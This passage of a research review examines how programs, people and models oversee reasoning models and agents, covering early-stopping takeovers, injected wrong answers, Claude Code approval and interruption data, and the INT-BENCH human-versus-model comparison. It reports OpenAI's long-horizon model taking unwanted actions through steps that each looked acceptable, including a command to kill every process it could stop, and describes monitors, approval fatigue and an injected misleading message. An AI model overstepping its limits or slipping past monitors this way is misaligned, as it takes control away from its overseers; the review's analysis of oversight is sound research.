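To separate the two stages, Qian and colleagues tried reminders without takeovers and takeovers without reminders on part of the test set.

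| | Alone | Reminders only | Takeovers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable, Qwen3-8B | 72% | 74% | 89% | 92% |
| Abstained on unanswerable, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36% | 32% | 61% | 60% |
| Tokens saved on overthinking, Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 22% | 42% |
| Tokens saved on overthinking, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | – | 3% | 11% | 15% |

On unanswerable questions, takeovers produced almost all of the effect. The models often detected that something was missing but kept guessing even after a reminder. Jiang and colleagues' solvers also often ignored clear feedback.

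Reminders did more against overthinking, at least for Qwen3-8B, where they alone saved 16% of tokens without lowering accuracy. The increase from 22% to 42% when the program used both is harder to interpret because the takeover thresholds also differed. S had to reach 6 before a takeover without reminders but only 0.25 with them, so one clearly positive estimate after the reminder was enough.

The threshold rule explains this gap. It picks the lowest threshold that spoils the fewest correct answers on 200 practice questions. With reminders, every threshold spoiled at least one answer, and 0.25 was the lowest that spoiled only one. Without reminders, 6 was the lowest threshold that spoiled none. A difference of one question therefore made the version with reminders much quicker to take over. The version without reminders was also slightly more accurate (94.1% compared with 92.5%), as one would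 expect from a more cautious rule.

### Training a model to obey a stop

SOMA has to infer from the text that a model has settled on an answer. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to signal this explicitly. Whenever a model's best answer changes, it writes a marker followed by the new answer, then a second marker that means either "continue" or "stop". An overseer can follow the answers without interpreting the reasoning, and can switch the second marker between "continue" and "stop".

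To create the training data, the researchers cut recorded traces off after each step, had the model answer immediately, and inserted its answer into the trace wherever the answer had changed. They then trained Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B on the edited traces. Neither model did worse on its tasks afterwards.

How often the models followed a swapped marker depended on the task. In competition mathematics, both followed every "stop" but only about a third of the instructions to continue. In a text game about cooking, one followed 55% of the stops and the other 64%. They almost never stopped straight after their first answer, but followed the marker more often as the reasoning went on. Thinking Intervention showed the opposite pattern, so inserting text earlier isn't always better. Cui and colleagues think the models had learned to associate stopping in this game with certain actions and lengths of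 reasoning.

In tests on recorded mathematics traces, a trained overseer that saw only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them could remove up to half of the wasted reasoning.

They also tested the markers in a grid world where the agent fails if it touches too many hazards. A program recorded the safe actions that the model considered. When the model settled on an unsafe action, the program used the last safe one instead, or did nothing if there was none. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%. The model had considered a safe action earlier in more than 80% of the cases where it settled on an unsafe one.

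The program could do this because its rules, built from earlier runs, identified unsafe actions almost perfectly. Language models that the researchers trained for the same job did much worse, with F1 scores of at most 66%. The safer agent also got somewhat less done, as its average reward before penalties for excessive violations fell from 4.64 to 3.99. Outside a grid world, the hard part is usually telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and the markers don't help much with that.

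### The answer now and the answer later

Stopping a model early always saves tokens, but it improves accuracy only if the answer the model would give now is more likely to be right than the one it would finish with. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, call the first probability the commitment and the second the verdict:

gain in accuracy from stopping = commitment − verdict

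Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance, q, of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first run and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first run and lower it by 25 in the second. The break-even rule's verdict, 1 − q, is the same for both runs, so even an overseer that knows q exactly can't tell from q alone whether to stop.

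Zhou and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when a model keeps reasoning after it can already answer correctly. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on MATH-500. At regular intervals, they had a copy of the run answer immediately. From each of the 379 points where this answer was right, they continued the reasoning four times. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2.

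The model occasionally abandoned a correct answer. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Nearly half of the total loss came from the 12 points where the original run had also ended wrong. Cui and colleagues likewise found that their models abandoned a correct answer in less than 3% of traces.

An overseer without an answer key doesn't know whether the current answer is right, so it can expect to gain less than the 3.6 points from stopping. If it is 90% sure, stopping gives 90% accuracy. Continuing keeps about 96.4% of the right answers, which gives 86.8% accuracy, and also repairs some of the wrong ones. Continuing is better if it repairs more than about a third of them.

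Even a rule that always stopped at the best recorded point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. It would also have saved 39% of the tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested several practical rules, but none of them both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

Accuracy is often lower among longer runs because runs on easy problems finish first, leaving the harder ones. This can make stopping early look more useful than it is. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the small model's unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points, entirely because of which runs were left. The answers in runs that kept going improved by 8.5 points.

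An overseer that looks only at behaviour can take over just before a model corrects its own mistake, as happened in one of SOMA's failures. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had made a mistake in simplifying a fraction and was rechecking its answer, 81/625, without naming a concern, which was the behaviour Jev was looking for. The takeover kept the wrong answer. When Qian and colleagues let the same run continue without it, the model noticed an inconsistency almost at once and reached the correct answer, 243/625.

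### Messages that state an answer

A message can also change a model's answer by stating a different one. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with complete worked solutions. Every step was correct, but the last line stated a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model repeated the wrong answer.

| Model | Parameters | Repeated the wrong answer |
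|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 3 billion | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 98% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | 1% |

The two larger models seem much less easily misled, but their test was also easier, because the smaller models saw a version with a more forceful closing statement. The larger models also attempted only 100 problems each. The difference is too large to dismiss, but it may not be due to size alone.

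In another test, Garcia varied the steps and the stated answer separately. Qwen3-8B gave the right answer this often:

| | Right answer stated | Wrong answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 35% |
| Faulty steps | 99% | 5% |

The steps made almost no difference when the stated answer was right. When it was wrong, they helped somewhat, but the model still repeated it in 65% of cases.

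These models read a finished solution and only had to report a result. Zhou and colleagues tested something closer to a live message. At 90 of the points where their small model had the right answer, they inserted "Wait, I made an error earlier. Rechecking carefully, the correct answer should be", followed by a wrong answer. When the model had to answer at once, it gave the inserted answer 64% of the time. When it could keep reasoning, it gave the inserted answer only 5% of the time and finished correctly 94% of the time, almost as often as without the inserted message.

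The effect of a message therefore depends as much on what the model does next as on its content. An answer stated by the overseer has the most influence when the model must reply immediately, as in INT-BENCH's Stop-and-Answer variant. If an overseer without an answer key states a wrong answer, a model that must reply immediately has no chance to recover.

The break-even rule gives a simple condition for stating an answer. Suppose the overseer's answer is right with probability c and the model copies it with probability k, and that otherwise the message changes nothing. The message then repairs a failure with probability a = kc and spoils a success with probability b = k(1 − c), so

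b/(a + b) = 1 − c

The copying rate k cancels out, so it affects how much stating an answer helps or hurts, but not whether the overseer should state it. An overseer that is right 80% of the time should state its answer only if the model's chance of failing alone is above 20%. With a reliable answer key, the threshold is close to zero, which is another reason why speaking almost every time helped in INT-BENCH. An overseer weaker than the model it oversees should usually not state its answer.

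This is probably too generous to the overseer, because it assumes the overseer is equally reliable on problems the model would fail and problems it would solve. In practice, both the overseer and the model will tend to fail on the hard ones. Pointing out a specific mistake is safer in this respect, since the model can check the objection against its own work. The model may also ignore the objection, as it often ignored SOMA's reminders.

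A model with room to keep reasoning may reject good advice as well as bad. Zhou and colleagues inserted wrong answers only where the model was already right, so it had correct work to return to. They didn't insert right answers into runs that were going wrong, which is when an overseer would most want the model to use the inserted answer.

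## People interrupting a model at work

In the experiments on inserted messages, researchers wrote the text and a program chose when to insert it. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let ordinary users do both. Their prototype, Hippo, displays DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a growing tree of topics. When the user has finished editing the tree, the model writes its answer from the revised reasoning.

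### Editing reasoning while it grows

If someone asks where to go for spring break, one branch might cover beach destinations, with smaller branches for popular and quieter beaches. Users could add, rewrite, delete or regenerate a node, and could pause the tree at any point. Hippo also paused automatically at some nodes to ask for information, such as the user's budget, though users could skip the question. GPT-4o chose these nodes by looking for places where the reasoning depended on something only the user would know. An early version stopped at every node, which demanded too much attention.

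The study had 16 participants, all regular chatbot users. Each worked through one personal dilemma with Hippo and another with a plain display, which showed the reasoning as ordinary text that they could also edit. One dilemma was whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The other was whether to step in when your ageing parents can't manage their money but don't want help.

All 16 participants answered feedback nodes and added or regenerated something in the tree. Without a feedback node, they rarely changed anything while the tree was growing. One participant said the reasoning made sense and needed no changes. With the plain display, only four participants typed in their own experiences or opinions, and the rest deleted text or left it alone. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

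A feedback node solves that problem by showing the user where to contribute and what to say. But GPT-4o then sets the timing, sometimes poorly. When a neuroscientist later tried Hippo on a question about memory, it stopped for his input on a point he didn't want to comment on. Another participant took repeated questions as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

Users could collapse part of the tree into a summary, but none of the 16 did so while it was growing, and only three did afterwards. Participants said they wanted to see all the steps as they appeared. The design may also have contributed, because the paper presents collapsing as something to do once the tree is complete, and one participant described it that way. A financial analyst who used Hippo for his own work collapsed each branch as it appeared.

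On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the reasoning at 4.19 with the plain display and 5.75 with Hippo. Their awareness of the model's assumptions rose from 4.69 to 6.25. Satisfaction with the answer rose only from 5.50 to 6.06, which could be chance. These ratings measure how people felt, and the dilemmas have no answer key, so the study can't show how often an edit improved the reasoning or made it worse. Pang and colleagues write in their abstract that users could quickly interrupt erroneous generations, but they report no error count and don't claim that feedback made the answers more accurate.

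Seven participants became more cautious about the final answer with Hippo, seven became less cautious and two were neutral. One of the less cautious said they had spent more time on the reasoning and therefore trusted the answer to reflect their feedback. That trust is justified only if the model uses the feedback, and the solvers Jiang and colleagues tested often didn't. With 16 people, an even split might just mean that Hippo had no consistent effect on caution.

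### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Much larger numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time of these measurements, it asked users by default to approve each action before running it. Users could switch to automatic approval and could also interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how the use of both options varies with the number of sessions a person has had.

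| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | roughly 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The two rows are consistent because approval and interruption are alternative ways to control the agent. Someone who checks every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, and so has little reason to interrupt. If they approve everything automatically, they can only redirect the agent by stopping it or waiting for it to finish.

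The higher interruption rate may reflect active monitoring by people who have learned when to step in, as Anthropic thinks, but the figures don't establish this. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as the company points out, and their turns may be longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a prompt led to about 5 actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. But if new users' turns also averaged 5 actions and experienced users' turns 12, interrupting 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions for new users, and interrupting 9% would mean 0.75 for experienced users. Experienced users could then interrupt nearly twice as large a share of turns while stepping in less often per action.

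The table doesn't necessarily show that individual users changed how they worked as they gained experience. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the post appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is indeed small in percentage points, although the rate nearly doubles.

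People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions of its own work. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. An overseer trained to imitate these interruptions would learn to stop many runs that were going well.

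A count of interruptions doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from a complete takeover. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) therefore adds two measures for people working alongside a web agent, the ratio of human steps to agent steps and how often the agent acts again after the person has stepped in.

None of the Claude Code figures show whether interrupting helped. Interrupting doesn't always help. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, the agent kept modifying the wrong animation parameter despite the user's corrections. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in a success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experts are better at steering. However, a model rated the users' expertise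 partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A session in which the user caught a mistake by Claude would therefore tend to count as expert, so the comparison can't separate the value of the correction from the user's knowledge of the task.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. Like Hippo's feedback nodes, these questions mean the user doesn't have to find the right moment to step in. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic notes that Claude may not be asking at the right moments and that some questions may be unnecessary.

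### How carefully people approve actions

Approving each action may be less strict oversight than it seems, because people can stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad.

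By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan just to refine it, but the difference matches how people and the agent divide the work. Anthropic's analysis of some 400,000 sessions found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who know what they want can judge whether a plan fits, but they may not understand a shell command.

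An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier that reviews each action before it runs. The last cell below is calculated from the published counts.

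| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is fatigue, though part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

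The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its check would have stopped in this test, and it was evaluating a product it was about to promote. Even so, the test setting alone can't easily explain 910 approvals of clearly dangerous commands.

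In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Safe actions now run without a prompt. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The February figures on automatic approval therefore describe habits formed under a different default. New users now start closer to how experienced users had chosen to work, watching the run and interrupting it if necessary.

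### A monitor that pauses the run and asks the user

An agent that works for days does more than even an attentive user can follow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company oversees a model built for such runs and used by its staff. OpenAI suspended internal access after the model took unwanted actions, some through sequences of steps that each looked acceptable. It then trained the model further and added a monitor before restoring limited access.

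OpenAI says the monitor follows the run as it develops and assesses the whole trajectory instead of each action separately. It checks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the monitor reads the model's private reasoning as well as its actions, although the company's earlier monitorability evaluations found that reasoning helps a monitor considerably.

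The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false, so the monitor doesn't have to be right every time. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had intervened. It's unclear from the published account how soon after an action the monitor pauses the session, or whether it can stop an action before it runs, as Claude Code's check does.

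OpenAI ran one test of the new safeguards, replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It published no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay was an easier test than new behaviour would be. Some of the replays may not have repeated the original problem, because the model doesn't act identically each time.

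The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have tried to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did nothing, so it was minor judged by its result, but an overseer deciding whether to pause the model would have had to judge it by its likely effect.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is the company's observation of its own system, and it can include only detected incidents. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It does not report the false alarm rate before or after those changes, or how often users chose to continue.

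That last figure would be especially useful because the person who decides is also waiting for the task to finish. An alert gives them more reason to look closely than a routine permission prompt does, since it appears only when the monitor flags a possible problem. But if only one alarm in twelve is real, as in the earlier example of a monitor with 10% error rates, a user who always presses "continue" will be right eleven times out of twelve. They could easily fall into the same habit as Anthropic's testers and press "continue" even when the alarm is real.

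## Problems in comparing human and model overseers

Teo and colleagues conclude that people intervene much less and much later than language models do. But in the Standard condition, a program made the models say after every 50 characters whether they wanted to intervene. Participants were not asked this and could just keep pressing a key to read on.

### Asking the same question over and over

Repeated questions can push up the intervention frequency of an overseer that is reluctant each time. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that leaves some randomness in their replies, so a model that leans strongly towards "no" will still occasionally say "yes". If the chance of a yes is h at each query, the chance of at least one yes in n queries is

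1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A model overseer with an independent 10% chance of intervening at each query has an 88% chance of intervening at least once over 20 queries. A person who has decided to keep reading probably doesn't reconsider that decision every eight or nine words.

GPT-5.2's behaviour must have another cause, because on code debugging it intervened at the first query even when longer increments cut the number of queries to about four per trace. With 50-character increments, its average stopping point was 50.6 characters, so at most about one run in 80 got past the first query. GPT-OSS-120B intervened nearly as early. On brain teasers, the average stopping points imply that each model answered yes to the first query at least three-quarters of the time.

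The case is different for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. A typical brain-teaser trace was about 1,200 characters long, or 24 increments. The table gives the constant chance of intervening at each increment that would produce each overseer's intervention frequency, and the average timing it would imply. The model figures come from all 500 brain teasers and the human figures from the 30 in the human study.

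| Overseer | Frequency | Constant chance per increment | Timing it implies | Actual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 8% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.93 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| People | 0.74 | 5% | 0.41 | 0.74 |

A fixed probability of intervening after each increment would nearly reproduce both averages for these two models, but not for people. People must have become much more likely to intervene as the trace went on, as one would expect from readers who wait for a reason.

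Gemini 3 Flash intervened selectively, in about 96% of the runs that were going to fail and 26% of those that were going to succeed. But these averages don't show how much of its high intervention rate came from the number of queries. Using longer increments, and so fewer queries, would help to settle this. If Gemini had a fixed 8% chance of intervening per query, four queries per trace would cut its intervention rate from 86% to about 28%. If it was responding to what the student wrote, the rate should hardly change. Teo and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-5.2, for which the answer was already fairly clear.

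### Messages after the last increment

Participants who reached the end of a trace could still write a message before moving on. In the formal description of the benchmark, a model's last decision comes before the final increment, so the models had no equivalent chance. Teo and colleagues don't say whether the 111 human interventions and their average timing of 0.74 include messages sent at the end.

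If end messages count, each presumably has a relative timing of 1 and raises the human average. The table shows what the remaining messages would look like for different numbers of end messages.

| Messages sent at the end | Average timing of the rest | Episodes interrupted before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.68 | 61% |
| 40 | 0.59 | 47% |
| 73 | 0.24 | 25% |

People may have written some of their messages after reading the whole attempt. The claim that people intervene later than models is still fairly safe, because about two thirds of the human messages would have to be of this kind before the rest were as early as the models' messages. Someone who reads to the end before writing has also waited to intervene. Setting these messages aside would strengthen the claim that people intervene less. They could, however, change the picture of how people oversee, since commenting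 on a finished attempt is more like marking it than interrupting a live run.

### What the Oracle comparison can show

The Oracle condition isn't an even comparison either, because the models' prompt included the verdict and the description of the human procedure mentions none.

The interaction that Teo and colleagues use to show that people and models respond differently to information also depends heavily on the two groups' starting intervention frequencies. Suppose people and models in the Oracle condition had both followed the verdict exactly, intervening only on the 24 failed puzzles. Both groups would then have a frequency of 0.80, up from 0.74 for people and down from 0.94 for models. The interaction would be −1.7 in log odds, even though both groups would have done the same thing with the same information.

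The actual counts give an interaction of −2.2, and adjusting for puzzles brings the published estimate to −2.60. About four fifths of the interaction in the counts therefore just repeats the gap between the groups under Standard. The timing interaction also mostly repeats the Standard gap, since the groups were 0.50 apart under Standard and 0.06 apart under Oracle. If they had been identical under Oracle, the interaction would have been slightly larger.

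The Oracle timings for models also leave out 31 of the 256 interventions, because the researchers couldn't locate them in the trace from the quoted words. This matters little, since the models' average would fall from 0.57 to 0.50 if all 31 belonged at the very start of the trace, and rise to 0.62 if they all belonged at the end.

Giving models the whole trace without the answer or the verdict would have been more useful. It would have shown whether they stopped interrupting because they could see the student's later steps or because they could see the word "correct".

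### Goals, effort and pay

The models' goal was to teach the student, while participants only had to help it solve the problems. This gave participants more reason to intervene, because a wrong answer left alone stays wrong, whereas an overseer trying to teach has a reason to hold back. The models still intervened more, so the gap would probably have been larger if both groups had the same goal. However, the models' Standard prompt also mentioned efficiency, which may have widened the gap by encouraging them to speak early.

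Effort is harder to judge. Participants had to type every message, and at $12 an hour, half a minute of typing takes ten cents' worth of time. The researchers mention no bonus for helping the student, so some of the 39 episodes in which people stayed silent may reflect a wish to get on with the study. But this doesn't explain why people intervened late, because reading three quarters of the trace and then typing is about the slowest way to do the job. Someone in a hurry would click through the trace without writing, or perhaps send a short hint at the beginning and skip the reading.

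Models bear no such cost, and promising them money in the prompt probably wouldn't recreate it. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Neither offering payment for correct answers nor telling the models to behave like human participants had a detectable effect on accuracy. The tasks didn't measure readiness to interrupt, so this evidence is indirect.

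People also oversaw six puzzles in a row after two practice ones, so by the fourth or fifth they could have learned that this student usually fails. A model began every episode with no memory of the others. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collects earlier warnings about such mismatches. One is that performance may not reflect competence, because the way an experimenter sets a task can make a person or a machine do badly at something they are able to do. INT-BENCH's models may be able to wait. GPT-5.2 showed no sign of this ability under any prompt the researchers tried, though none of those prompts included an example of a student who recovers.

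### Episodes without an intervention

Average timing can mislead because it covers only the runs in which the overseer intervened. Suppose one overseer interrupts one run in ten, 10% of the way through, and another interrupts all ten, 30% of the way through. The first overseer has the earlier average, even though it let nine runs finish without interruption.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can't leave those patients out when estimating how long people survive, so they use survival analysis, which counts each of them as having survived at least that long. Here, "survival" means that a run continues without an interruption. At each increment k, let dₖ be the number of runs interrupted there and nₖ the number still running uninterrupted just before. Then

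hₖ = dₖ/nₖ

S(k) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ)

The hazard hₖ is the chance of an interruption at increment k, given that none has come earlier. S(k) is the share of episodes still uninterrupted after increment k. An episode with no interruptions stays in the denominator n to the end, so it lowers the hazard at every increment.

The published averages are enough for a simple version, the average share of a trace that went by before an interruption or the end:

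average share = φ × τ_rel + (1 − φ) × 1

| Overseer, brain teasers | Average timing, interventions only | Average share, all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| All models, 30 puzzles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| People, 30 puzzles | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Leaving out the silent episodes therefore doesn't explain the difference between people and models, since including them widens it slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. Leaving them out does make Gemini 3 Flash look quicker to interrupt in mathematics, where its average timing of 0.46 excludes the 63% of problems on which it said nothing. With those problems included, its average share is 0.80, about the same as for people on brain teasers. Because the tasks differ, this doesn't show that Gemini is as patient as a person, but it is evidence that not all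 language models interrupt early.

A full survival analysis could also ask what triggers an intervention. The researchers could fit the hazard with

log(h/(1 − h)) = aₖ + b × model + c × error + uₚ + vₛ

Here aₖ describes how the chance of an interruption changes over the trace, b is the difference between models and people, and c measures how much that chance rises once the student has made a visible mistake. The last two terms allow the number of messages to vary by participant and puzzle. If people wait for mistakes and models don't, c should differ between them, and that difference would be more informative about good oversight than the average timing is.

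### How much the sample can bear

Since the published analysis has no term for participants, it treats six decisions by one person as if six different people had made them. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. Teo and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.3, the 150 human episodes in each condition would be worth about 60 independent ones, and the margin of error on the human frequency of 74% would grow from 7 points to 11. Even if every participant did the same thing six times over, the margin would be 17 points, which just keeps people below the models' 94%.

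The correction casts more doubt on the claim that people hardly changed between conditions. Each condition had different participants, and the groups weren't quite alike (12 of the 25 Standard participants were parents, compared with 17 of the 25 in Oracle). Frequency rose by 5 points, but with ρ at 0.3 the true change could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 20. That range is too wide to show that full information left people's behaviour unchanged.

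The 360 model episodes come from only four models, which the analysis treats as one kind of overseer. On the full set of brain teasers, their average timing ranges from 0.05 to 0.36. The pooled average of 0.24 describes none of them well, and adding or removing one model would change it considerably. Even the model that intervened latest did so far earlier than people, so the finding that people intervene later holds for every model tested. The finding that people intervene less often is weaker, because Gemini's frequency of 0.86 is only about 12 points above the human figure.

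The comparison on runs that would have succeeded uses only six puzzles and 30 human episodes per condition. In the Standard condition, people intervened in 37% of these episodes, with a margin of error of about 17 points before any correction for repeated decisions. Six puzzles are also too few to generalise from. A sign test would give p = 0.03 if the models intervened more often than people on all six, but p = 0.22 if they did so on five and less often on the sixth. Each puzzle has only one trace, which could be unusual, perhaps because the student reached the right answer by a route that looked wrong.

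### The labeller was also a teacher

GPT-5.2 labelled all the messages, including its own, which made up roughly a quarter of the model-written ones. Its labels could be biased towards its own style of message, but it isn't clear what that bias would look like, because a label like "full solution revealed" describes a message without praising it.

The labelling prompts describe every message as the work of an "LLM teacher". If the researchers used them unchanged for the human messages, they accidentally hid from GPT-5.2 which messages humans had written, though a typing error such as "simplfy" could still have suggested a human author. The prompts also included the point in the trace where each message arrived. The label for a message's function might reasonably depend on that, but the label for solution leakage shouldn't, and an early hint may seem more revealing than the same hint given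 late.

The labelling errors would have to be large and all in one direction to explain away the main difference. GPT-5.2 labelled 97% of Standard model messages and 68% of Standard human messages as giving away at least the key mechanism. For the human share to equal the models', it would have to have understated how much about 33 of the 111 Standard human messages gave away, which seems unlikely. Still, two people could have labelled all 230 human messages in a day or so.

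### A rule that stands in for a person

One way to avoid the mismatches between people and models is to replace the person with a program. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe did this in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) to study agents that ask unnecessary questions. In their small test environment, an agent sees a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and a list of three items. The agent should act if only one draft is addressed to Sam and ask if two are. The first agents they studied asked a question in more than 80% of cases where the request was already clear.

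The overseer is a fixed rule that is given the item the request refers to. When the agent asks needlessly, the overseer intervenes and supplies the correct action. The researchers used these interventions to find where in each model's internal calculations the choice between asking and acting is made. In one agent, Qwen2.5-3B, they then adjusted those calculations during the run whenever the model seemed about to ask about a request it internally represented as clear. Needless questions and other failures fell from around 90 per 200 episodes to fewer than 25.

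No person intervened in any of these episodes, despite the paper's title. Zavattari and colleagues are open about this, and they tested whether people would agree with the rule. An independent annotator judged 60 episodes without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

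Correcting three of the annotator's verdicts, which were keying errors, raised the κ between the annotator and the rule from 0.79 to 0.90. If both called for an intervention in about half the episodes, they agreed on about 57 of the 60. In another 60 episodes, some from before the adjustment and some from after it, the need for intervention fell by 81% according to the same annotator and by 87% according to the rule. The first author also served as an annotator and agreed with the rule even more closely, but in one study the episode labels on screen revealed the correct answer.

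This is a much better check than INT-BENCH's message labels received, but it supports a narrower claim than the phrase "human interventions" suggests. The annotators read finished episodes and said whether each one deserved an intervention. They didn't decide when to step in during a live run, and they had no reason to skip any episodes.

Zavattari and colleagues simulated limited attention with a second program that applies the same rule but watches only some of the episodes. It starts by watching half. After catching a failure it watches the next episode for certain, and each clean episode it sees makes it less watchful, down to a 5% chance. The burden on this overseer is

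B = (W + 2I)/N

where W is the number of episodes watched, I the number of interventions and N the total. In one test of the agent Phi-4, the program watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, giving a burden of (61 + 20)/200 = 0.405, three quarters of it from watching.

INT-BENCH doesn't measure the burden of watching, so this is a useful addition. But the researchers didn't test whether real people's attention follows such a pattern, and the results depend a lot on luck. In one experiment, the estimated reduction in burden ranged from 45% to 95% depending on which episodes the program happened to watch. A rule can therefore stand in for people's judgement of a clear-cut mistake, but it can't yet predict when a person would notice one.

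### What published guidance asks for

Many benchmarks have no human comparison. In the 2025 review *Measuring what Matters*, 146 papers presented a human baseline and 305 did not. Teo and colleagues did more than most by including people who read the same traces and by publishing the participants' pay, instructions and interface.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, lists what readers need to interpret a human baseline, including who the participants were, the conditions they worked under and their incentives. Under the standard, developers should also report which scores would count as evidence for or against a capability, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. Most of this applies to comparisons of overseers too, although the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed comparison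 could meet it. INT-BENCH would do well on the description of participants but less well on test conditions, because readers can't tell whether people saw the verdict, how their last messages count or how many of them used AI tools to write.

### A fairer test

The researchers could start without recruiting new participants. They have 111 messages that people wrote in the Standard condition, and they know where in the trace each one belongs. They could insert each message at that point and let Qwen2.5-7B continue ten times, then run ten more continuations from the same point without the message. This would take about 2,200 continuations, far fewer than the 16,111 already run for the models' messages. For messages written after the end of the trace, they would need to make a small change so that the student can revise a finished attempt. They should test the models' messages on the same 30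 puzzles in the same way, so that neither group gets credit for answers that would have changed by chance.

The idea of judging a teacher by what its student then achieves predates INT-BENCH. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) studied whether, when and how one language model should intervene with explanations to improve another's performance. INT-BENCH judged its models this way but not its human participants.

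A new experiment could then remove the main mismatches:

- **Information.** People and models both work in three conditions: the trace in increments, the whole trace, and the whole trace with the verdict. All of them have the reference solution in every condition, or none of them do.
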